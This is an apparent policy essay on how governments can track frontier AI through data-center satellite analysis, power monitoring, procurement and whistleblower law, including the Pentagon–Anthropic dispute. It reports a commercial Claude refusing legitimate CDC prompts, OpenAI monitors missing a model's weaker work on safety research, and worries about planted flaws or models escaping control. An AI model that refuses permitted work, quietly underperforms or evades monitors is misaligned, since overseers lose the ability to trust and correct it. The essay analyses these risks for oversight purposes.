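Epoch AI, which maintains the largest public database of this kind, starts with a lead, such as a press release, a news story, a social media post or an entry in someone else's list. For example, The New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. Epoch AI's analysts searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, found long buildings there and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. A search for one company's site sometimes turns up another's. The analysts found Amazon and Microsoft buildings in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's.

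Analysts then check that the building isn't a warehouse. A modern AI data center has cooling units on the roof or along the walls, rows of backup generators, and a substation nearby. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite show land clearing and new roofs, but each pixel covers ten meters. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need pixels of 30 centimeters or less, and they have to buy those images. An image costs from a few hundred to several thousand dollars, which is trivial for a government watching a site that cost $36 billion.

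The cooling equipment reveals the power because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate a unit's capacity from its type, size and fans. Epoch AI's *Methodology* then uses two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

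IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole site's power divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gives the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons per minute. Engineers count three gallons per minute as one cooling ton, which for a tower is 4,396 watts, so the permit implies:

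144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 212 megawatts

Few estimates come that close. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be half or double the model's figure. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that estimate, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of those same cases. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For an estimate of 500 megawatts, the true figure would then usually be between about 360 and 700 megawatts.

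Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't work on them, even though a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

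Analysts can reduce these errors by combining sources. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI collected six estimates, some based on reported power capacity and others on cooling equipment or chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

The last step, estimating chips from power, requires knowing the type of chip inside, which satellite images can't show. Epoch AI usually infers the type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for four sites to show how much the type matters.

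| Site | Chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 1, September 2024 | Nvidia H100 | 139 MW | 100,000 | 720,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana, November 2026 | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790,000 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | Nvidia Blackwell | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1.18 million |
| Horinger, China, August 2026 | Huawei Ascend | 170 MW | 81,000 | 480,000 |

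A gigawatt of Blackwell chips has about two and a half times the computing power of a gigawatt of Huawei chips. Guessing the wrong chip could therefore distort an estimate of a data center's computing power more than miscounting its cooling fans.

### What a gigawatt could train

Suppose that images reveal a new site with a gigawatt for its servers. A server with eight H100s has a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per chip, so 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. The site could hold:

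1,000 ÷ 130 × 100,000 ≈ 770,000 chips

At 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, all of them together would do about 3 × 10^20 operations per second. A training run at the old American reporting threshold would take:

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^20) ≈ 330,000 seconds, or just under four days

If the gigawatt also had to cover cooling and networking, the site would hold perhaps 510,000 chips and training would take almost six days. Either way, a government can conclude that the owner has the means to train a frontier model in under a week.

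Images can't show whether the owner does so. The owner could instead use the same chips for those four days to answer customers' questions or run thousands of small experiments, and the building would look the same. The federation's report concludes that satellite images are better for tracking construction than activity, because once a site is finished there may be little to see beyond cars in the parking lot.

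Images don't show who is using the chips either. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, and Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic started using the chips around the end of that month. An image from June 15 shows no major change since February except some solar panels. Someone relying on that image would still have attributed the chips to Musk's company rather than to Anthropic, one of its main competitors. Anthropic, Musk's company and the coding-tool maker Cursor all use Colossus 2, and outsiders often can't find out how tenants divide a site.

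Anthropic's announcement of the deal also provided a check on Epoch AI's earlier figures. Anthropic reported more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 chips for Colossus 1, while Epoch AI had listed 340 megawatts and 230,000 chips. Epoch AI's chip count came largely from Musk's posts on X, so the similar counts are better evidence that Anthropic's and Musk's statements agree than that the satellite analysis was accurate.

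### From 13 sites to 96

Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, which had about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026 the database had 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The world's stock of AI chips had roughly doubled over the same period, so Epoch AI had to find new sites quickly just to keep the database's share from falling. A copy of the database from late November lists 96 sites.

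On December 3 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because Epoch AI is uncertain about both the computing power at each site, which it estimates from fans and permits, and the world total, which it estimates from chip sales. An official using the database can't tell whether it omits a fifth of the world's AI computing power or more than two-thirds.

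Epoch AI looks for the largest data centers first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the sites missing from its database tend to be smaller or older. Epoch acknowledges that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. A government worried about the next record-breaking training run can accept these gaps, because such a run needs a site that is hard to overlook. The database is much less useful for finding every group that could repeat last year's record run.

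For the largest sites, the main advantage is that a government can learn about them long before anyone trains a model there. Builders have taken between one and 3.6 years to get from the start of construction to a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* predicts that no site will have much more computing power than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. A company could still surprise observers by converting an existing building, as xAI did in 2024, but it would need a much bigger power supply.

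Updates are irregular because they depend on when someone files a document or buys an image. The entries can also change for reasons that have little to do with chips. When xAI removed some chillers from Colossus 1 in September 2025, Epoch AI cut its estimate by a quarter, or 67,000 H100-equivalents. It restored the estimate in November, when a third substation was due to supply the building. xAI may have switched off that much computing capacity for two months, or it may only have changed the cooling.

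### A rhythm in the power supply

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* whether electricity use could reveal if a site is training a model, which images can't show. In a large training run, thousands of chips process a batch of data at the same time, then exchange results before starting the next batch. Calculating takes more power than communicating, so the power drawn by the whole site rises and falls about once a second. Chips answering users' questions have no common rhythm, because requests arrive at random and finish at different times.

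The rhythm drifts because each step takes as long as the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or a network link is congested. A detector that looks for one fixed frequency therefore loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues instead used a technique from passive sonar that follows a tone as its pitch changes. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of the training runs that an operator didn't try to hide, with false alarms in 1% of cases. It needs only two meter readings a second.

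At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a site that trained nothing would still set off about three alarms a day, because each test uses five minutes of data and a day has 288 such periods. Inspectors would therefore have to combine many readings before visiting a site. Kimpson and colleagues combined a full day of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In the simulations, at least 87% of runs were still detectable over a day even when operators used the most effective method of making detection harder.

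The researchers had no measurements from a real data center with many chips, so nobody knows how well the method would work in one. Other equipment with a similar cycle can also cause false detections. Reinforcement learning may be harder to recognize than pre-training, because the model spends much of its time generating answers, which resembles serving customers. The method also does not show what the model can do.

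A government would also need permission to install the meter, or a law that requires one. Most American businesses already have smart meters, but these typically record electricity use every 15 minutes or hour. The meter in the simulations would take 1,800 readings in 15 minutes.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer can train a model across several buildings. Normally all the chips exchange updates after every batch, which is easiest when they are close together. In distributed training, each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it for several steps before combining its changes with those from the other sites. The sites communicate less often, so they can be farther apart.

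Distributed training, in which several sites work on one model, makes it harder to analyze large sites first. Anthropic uses chips in Indiana, Mississippi and Tennessee, and Epoch AI's database doesn't record whether the sites work together. Their combined computing power is the most the company could use for one training run, while that of the largest site is the most it could use without distributed training. Including Anthropic's rented share of Colossus 2 would raise both figures by an unknown amount.

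Small sites are a more serious problem for monitoring. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers a covert training run spread over hundreds of them. "Dark compute" means computing power that its owner hasn't declared under some future treaty. The smallest site in the analysis has 16 H100s and draws about 26 kilowatts with cooling, roughly as much as 20 American homes. No satellite would pick it out, but a utility would immediately notice a home using that much power.

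Steady electricity use can distinguish an AI training site from other businesses. Utilities measure steadiness with the load factor, which is a customer's average use divided by its peak use. A typical business, which closes at night, has a load factor of about 0.5, while a site that trains around the clock is close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings with an average load of at least 50 kilowatts, Parshall found only six with a typical monthly load factor above 0.9, which would leave few buildings to inspect.

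Utilities have looked for hidden electricity use before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year at roughly 4,000 sites, an average of 24 kilowatts each. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power it billed for, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. This precedent is encouraging for tracking AI but imperfect, because the method detects unbilled power and an AI developer can pay its bill.

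Grid data would narrow the search, but in many of Parshall's scenarios inspectors would still have to make around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as the American workplace safety agency makes now. Collecting detailed data from customers' meters also raises privacy concerns, which Parshall leaves for others to resolve.

The analysis also leaves out power generated off the grid, which can be a large omission, as Colossus shows. In the spring of 2025, grid records would have shown Colossus 1 drawing 150 megawatts, little more than half of what its computing equipment could use. Analysts would still have noticed the site, but they could easily have underestimated its size.

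For now, distributed training seems a bigger problem for a future treaty than for a government following the leading developers. Parshall calculates that a single site able to complete 10^27 operations in two years would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, and that satellites can readily find facilities larger than about 10 megawatts. The leading companies are openly building sites 30 times that size because they want their models sooner.

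### Horinger, Zhangbei and Johor

Satellites can photograph data centers in China as easily as in Tennessee, so their images are one of the few sources that don't depend on the developer's country. Epoch AI's analysts have followed a Huawei site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, since builders began clearing land in October 2023. They had no permits like those available in the US, so they looked for signs of operation in the images. A satellite camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves a colored smear. Vapor above a cooling tower suggests that the chips below are producing heat.

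Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that by August 2026 the site had the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of Colossus 2. The estimate depends on Chinese reports as well as images. For example, Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the wider Horinger area. If Huawei had filled every rack, the site would have a third more computing power.

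Alibaba's site at Zhangbei is larger, at about 130,000 H100-equivalents. Together the two sites have computing power equal to about a fifth of what Chinese companies had legally acquired by the end of 2025. Epoch AI tracks other sites in China, but much of the country's computing power may be in buildings that are too small or too ordinary to notice. Chinese substations are often indoors, which removes one of the features analysts look for.

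A count of sites inside China would also miss the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A company called DayOne operates one of the five largest sites by power in Epoch AI's database, in Johor, Malaysia. The published table lists no chip owner or user for it. The tenant could be from any country, and a government would need the rental contract, or someone who has seen it, to find out which.

### Papers, job advertisements and online traces

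Research papers can reveal what happened inside a data center, if the developer publishes them. DeepSeek's report on V3 included training figures that no image of a building could have provided, but it appeared only after training had ended. A company that stops publishing may have something to hide, or may just want to keep information from its competitors.

Job advertisements appear earlier but are less specific. If a cloud company advertises for electricians and server technicians in a small town, it probably has a building there, which analysts can look for in satellite images. Analysts learn very little from an advertisement for reinforcement learning engineers, since every leading developer wants them. Companies can also easily leave old vacancies online or word new ones vaguely, so a change in hiring rarely establishes much by itself, but it does give analysts a reason to look at other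 evidence.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) assessed online traces more systematically in *Signals in the Noise*. They were looking for AI systems that operate outside human control rather than training runs, but some of the traces overlap. They interviewed 14 specialists and rated 12 kinds of trace by how feasible they are to collect and how much they would help detection. These are six of the ratings.

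| Trace | Feasibility | Value for detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users' published conversations with misbehaving AI | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings | High | Medium |
| Public code, including leaked access keys | High | Medium |
| Databases of AI incidents | High | Medium |
| Activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low |

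The traces that are easiest to collect mostly come from AI systems already in use. Published conversations can reveal that a released model deceives people, but there are no such conversations for a model that only its developer's staff can use. Procurement records and filings are the most relevant for tracking developers, and SpaceX's S-1 shows how precise they can be. Public code might accidentally reveal an unreleased product, but governments can't rely on that happening.

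Bollinger and colleagues call open-source intelligence "complementary, not primary", because companies hold the most informative records, such as logs of what a model did. They also note that nobody has tested their framework on a confirmed case of an AI system escaping control. For tracking frontier developers, their judgment seems right about papers, job postings and code, but it seems to underrate open sources on data centers. In January 2026, counting the chillers in a recent image of Colossus 2 gave a better estimate of the site's power than the company's advertised figure.

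## Learning from government contracts: the Pentagon and Anthropic

The federal government also buys from AI developers, and as a customer it can learn things that satellite images don't show. It can require documents as a condition of the sale, inspect the seller's security, test a model before accepting it, and then use the model every day. It needs no reporting law to do this, because it can buy from another developer if the seller refuses.

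In February 2026, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a dispute with Anthropic, one of four leading American developers with which it had agreements. Anthropic sued, and the court files show in unusual detail what the Pentagon knew about its supplier.

### What the Pentagon could see

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Pentagon investigators vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. In July 2025 the department gave the company a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to build AI into its work. Google, OpenAI and xAI got agreements with the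 same ceiling that summer. On projects like these, the supplier's engineers usually work with the people who use the model, and both groups learn what it can't do.

The department and outside cloud companies tested each new Claude model before putting it to use. They gave it prompts that resembled real tasks and compared its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests. Once a model was in service, the company couldn't see what officials typed or the risk scores that a monitoring tool attached to their prompts. Unusually, the government knew more than the developer about how this version of Claude behaved in use.

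Everyday use also reveals faults that a benchmark can miss. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix this. That version's safeguards didn't suit the agency's work, a problem that a tester using standard questions could easily have missed.

All this knowledge was about models that Anthropic had delivered. By late February 2026, while the two sides argued over Claude, Anthropic's staff were already using a stronger model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos before giving anyone outside the company access to it. The court's order doesn't date those briefings or mention any contract that required them.

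### Two limits on military use

The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to use Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. It asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

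Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Pentagon a technical reason and a more political one. He said Claude couldn't yet be trusted to fight without human control and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing laws weren't written to cover. Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

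The Pentagon has a stronger case than its rhetoric suggested. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses of a product the military depends on. A commander in the middle of an operation shouldn't have to wonder whether a contract allows the next step. But Anthropic's limits were only contractual. It had no technical way to enforce them, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

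Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27. More than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might compromise government systems. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest contract draft.

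### Two laws, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws with different definitions of a supply chain risk. Anthropic had to challenge his use of each law in a different court, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
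| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it publicly, without first giving the company a chance to respond. She also found no basis for treating Anthropic as a potential saboteur. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped that claim because Anthropic can't reach a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. Government lawyers argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

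The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) took that second fear seriously. It noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had already stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The Pentagon would also need new versions because it couldn't use AI systems "trapped in amber", according to a passage of the ruling quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deceptive, subversive acts. She warned that the next supplier would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's terms and becoming a national security threat.

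Both cases depended partly on whether a customer can tell that a supplier has changed a model. Lin pointed out that the government had offered no evidence that its own tests would miss a planted flaw. That finding concerns what the lawyers filed, though, and the research is less reassuring. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's weaker work on safety research, even though nobody at the company had tried to hide anything. The Pentagon was right to worry about hidden changes, but it had much less reason to worry about Anthropic in particular, because it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands.

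Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. The Pentagon had already stopped using Claude by early October, later than planned because so many of its systems contained the model, according to a BBC report cited in iNews24's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026).

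### What the government stopped learning

Agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Trump's order. The personnel office blocked it, the Treasury removed it and the State Department told staff to cancel everything. Offices in the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, removed Anthropic's products from their systems in early March. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

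That last cut may have mattered most for safety. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with the nuclear agency to flag dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons. Lin doesn't identify the projects that the stop-work orders halted, but if this was one of them, the government interrupted work on one of the risks it most wanted to understand. She blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders on March 26, after 27 days, but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers.

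Anthropic kept sharing information about its newest model, Mythos, with officials. It gave government partners access and stayed in frequent contact with several agencies about it. Amodei discussed the model with White House officials on April 17, and according to news reports from around that time, the NSA and NASA were starting to use it. In July CAISI published its own test scores for Mythos Preview. Nothing on the public record shows that officials learned less about Anthropic's unreleased models because of the break. These exchanges depended on goodwill and separate arrangements, which continued despite the fight over the Pentagon's terms.

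The Pentagon itself presumably learns less about Claude now. Because it no longer installs Claude, it has no reason to run acceptance tests on each new version, and its staff no longer notice when a version gets better or worse at their work. It has probably learned more about Anthropic's competitors. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). It can compare those companies' models with one another, but less easily with Anthropic's, which are among the strongest available.

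A more speculative risk is that suppliers may become less candid. Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A government without a reporting law should want this kind of information. Anthropic volunteered it during a negotiation that ended with the company being blacklisted.

Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. They may also put less in writing. According to the appeals court, Anthropic lost its place as a supplier because it refused a contract term, so a supplier that described the same weaknesses and then signed should be safe. A cautious lawyer might still advise the supplier to sign without mentioning the weaknesses.

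### What purchasing rules ask for

Most federal buyers can't spend 18 months vetting a company, so they rely on standard terms. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, set the general policy in two memoranda in April 2025. One covers the use of AI and requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems before relying on them for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The other, M-25-22, covers buying AI and directs agencies to write contracts that let them keep testing and monitoring a system, and that require the vendor to give notice before adding new AI features.

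Neither memorandum covers national security systems, so the Pentagon's most sensitive uses of AI fall outside both. M-25-22 also excludes ordinary commercial products that contain some AI. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, one question in deciding whether a product is excluded is whether it has substantial purposes apart from AI. A third memorandum, from December 2025, calls for vendors of language models to provide documents such as a model card and a usage policy, which many developers already publish.

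The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the rest of the government, has tried to go further. In March 2026 it published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Contractors would have to identify every AI system they used in performing a contract, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). They would also have to disclose modifications to the models, according to another firm, Gibson Dunn (2026). Disclosing modifications could be valuable because the government would know when to test a model again.

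The same draft would have given the government a license to use the AI for "any lawful" purpose, the term Anthropic had just refused. GSA proposed a narrower version in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the new version pulled back from the broad license and exempted trade secrets from the duty to provide documentation. The exemption is understandable, but developers tend to regard their training methods, computing power and internal research results as trade secrets. A buyer could receive every required document and still lack most of what an official tracking frontier AI would want to know.

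Many contractors couldn't supply that information anyway. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, this company would have had to vouch for the developer of the underlying model. But it deals with the developer only through a standard online agreement that it can't negotiate, so it knows little more about the developer than the government does.

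These terms don't cover a model that a developer keeps for its own researchers, because they apply to systems that a contractor supplies or uses for the government's work. Contracts reveal some models the public can't buy, such as Claude Gov. But a developer that sells nothing to the government, directly or through a reseller, doesn't have to give it any documents under these rules. Almost no Chinese developers would be covered, since the March draft prohibits foreign AI systems.

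The government receives documents on its purchasing schedule, when a developer submits a bid, renews a contract or supplies a new version. By then, the developer may have been using its next model internally for months.

An agency could write a better term, asking a supplier for notice within, say, 30 days of starting internal use of a model clearly more capable than the one it sells. A developer might agree, since it would be telling one customer in confidence. But it could refuse at little cost. The Pentagon's $200 million, spread over two years, comes to at most $25 million a quarter, about 0.25% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

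Exclusion is a far more serious threat than losing one contract. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures against it would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, mostly because other companies would stop buying from it. I doubt this threat would work well for obtaining information. Even on the appeals court's broad reading, a supply chain risk involves manipulating a product, and a company that keeps its test results to itself hasn't changed how its model works. A government that used the threat anyway would probably get the documents it named and very little else.

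### A buyer judging its own purchase

The Pentagon's rules call for its under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment before the department designates a supplier under the defense procurement law. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He said his office had taken over this work for AI because of its expertise. That may be true, but he was judging a company that was refusing his terms.

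The department had used Claude for about two years before it first recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic, on March 2. In a memorandum that day, Michael wrote that the risk had grown during the talks from a manageable business negotiation to "an unacceptable national security threat." The model hadn't changed in that time, and the government didn't claim that its audit had found any tampering. Whichever court was right about the law, an official in another agency couldn't have used this rating to learn how dangerous Claude was.

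A buyer on good terms with its supplier has an incentive not to report serious faults. Once staff rely on a model for their work, reporting a fault means delay, expense and perhaps questions about who chose the model. The Pentagon took more than seven months to remove Claude, even though the President had demanded it. An official who only suspected that a model was unreliable would have good reason to wait for more evidence.

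Anthropic's dispute was unusual because the seller insisted that its own product wasn't good enough. Most buyers would want such a warning. But the Pentagon could reasonably suspect that Anthropic's values were influencing its technical advice, because the company had made ethical and technical arguments at the same time. A tester with no stake in the contract could have checked the technical claim separately, for example by measuring how often Claude misidentified a target.

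Buyers also have to know which model they are judging. The commercial version of Claude, which frustrated the CDC, had different safeguards from Claude Gov, so an agency that tested one would have learned only a limited amount about the other. Anthropic had a legitimate reason to offer both, but a less honest supplier could deliver a version tuned for the buyer's acceptance tests, much as Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for a leaderboard. A contract could guard against this by requiring the supplier to explain how the delivered model differs from the ones it sells to others and uses internally.

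Information an agency gathers as a buyer is of little use for tracking AI unless its purchasing office shares it. The NSA, which applies the June 2026 order's threshold, is part of the Pentagon, so it is well placed to get the department's test results, but CAISI is in another department. A standard contract term could let any agency share its test results and failure reports with both the NSA and CAISI while protecting trade secrets. The Pentagon's comparisons of successive Claude models would be good to share first, but they may well be classified, and the department has stopped adding to them.

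## Whistleblowers: OpenAI's exit agreements and the laws that followed

A developer's employees know about models that it has never sold, submitted for testing or described in a system card. Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them to admit it existed or to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. The news site Vox revealed the terms that month, in reports quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

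Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. It also reported that in two cases people had a week to decide whether to sign.

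On May 23 OpenAI released most former employees from the agreements. It told them that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", in a message seen by Bloomberg (*OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). But the threat of losing vested units can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out, and nobody knows how many former employees would otherwise have spoken to officials.

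In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to tolerate open debate, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Their most contentious request was that companies not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. A company could fairly object that the employee would decide when a channel had failed.

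The Washington Post reported in July that whistleblowers had also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws that protect investors. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal regulators and to give up any reward for doing so. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. OpenAI answered that its policy protected such disclosures and that it had already changed its departure process. The SEC doesn't normally confirm its investigations, so outsiders can't tell what it did with the complaint. Senator Chuck Grassley's office said he also wrote to Altman about the agreements.

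### Dangerous but legal

Removing a gag clause from a contract doesn't stop a company from firing someone for speaking out. Whistleblower laws are meant to prevent this, but most protect only people who report lawbreaking. The people who signed the 2024 letter pointed out that many of the risks they feared didn't involve breaking the law.

Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower protection, say that existing law gives AI researchers little. The federal law that protects warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" covers only government employees. Other federal laws protect private employees who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against investors. Most state laws, though not New York's, protect only reports of legal violations.

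The end of the federal reporting rule widened this gap. Under the rule, if a developer had left a large training run out of a mandatory report to the Commerce Department, an employee who revealed the omission would have been reporting a violation of federal law. Today the company has no federal duty to report the run, so the same employee would be revealing a lawful business secret.

Securities law offers a way around this in some cases. If a company tells investors that its models are under control and its engineers know otherwise, the engineers can report a possible fraud. This option has become more useful to Anthropic's employees since the company went public, because federal law protects employees of public companies who report such fraud. But the protection covers reports of misleading statements, and a company that has said nothing about a model may not have misled anyone.

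### What California and Europe protect

In June 2025, experts convened by California's governor recommended clear whistleblower protections as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), summed up the approach as "trust but verify". The state passed SB 53 three months later.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill |
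| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who gets protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through their work | Employees and independent contractors, current or former |
| What they can report | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law; failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
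| Who can receive it | The state's Attorney General, federal authorities, some managers and colleagues | The company, public authorities and, under strict conditions, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, some managers and colleagues |
| Start of protection | January 1, 2026 | August 2, 2026 | Not yet law |

SB 53 protects few whistleblowers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety may not qualify, even if they know more than anyone about a new model's abilities. An older California law protects any employee who reports a legal violation to the government, so that engineer could safely report a breach of SB 53 but not a danger that breaks no law.

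The danger must also meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, though the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that it does. Even so, an employee who finds a hole in a test network would have trouble saying in advance that the hole could lead to a disaster on that scale.

The law's internal channel could be more useful. Large developers must let these employees report anonymously and update them every month on any investigation. They must also pass the reports to officers and directors at least quarterly, so a director who has read a warning can't later claim ignorance. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymized information each year on the reports the state receives, which should give the first official count of AI whistleblowers in California.

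On November 24, 2025, the European Union's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports. The EU's whistleblower directive only began to protect reports of AI Act breaches on August 2, 2026, more than eight months later. Until then, people who used the channel had to rely on anonymity or on the directive's protection for related subjects, such as product safety and privacy.

The European rules protect more people than California's. They also cover more kinds of misconduct, because the AI Act imposes more duties. But most employees of the leading developers work in the United States. The AI Office can read their reports, but it has little power to reinstate them if they are fired for reporting.

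### A bill in Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced in the U.S. Senate on May 15, 2025, would fill much of the federal gap. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it didn't decide within 180 days, sue in federal court and request a jury trial. An employee who won would get the job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that included legal costs. No employment contract could waive these rights, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not block a report to Congress or a regulator.

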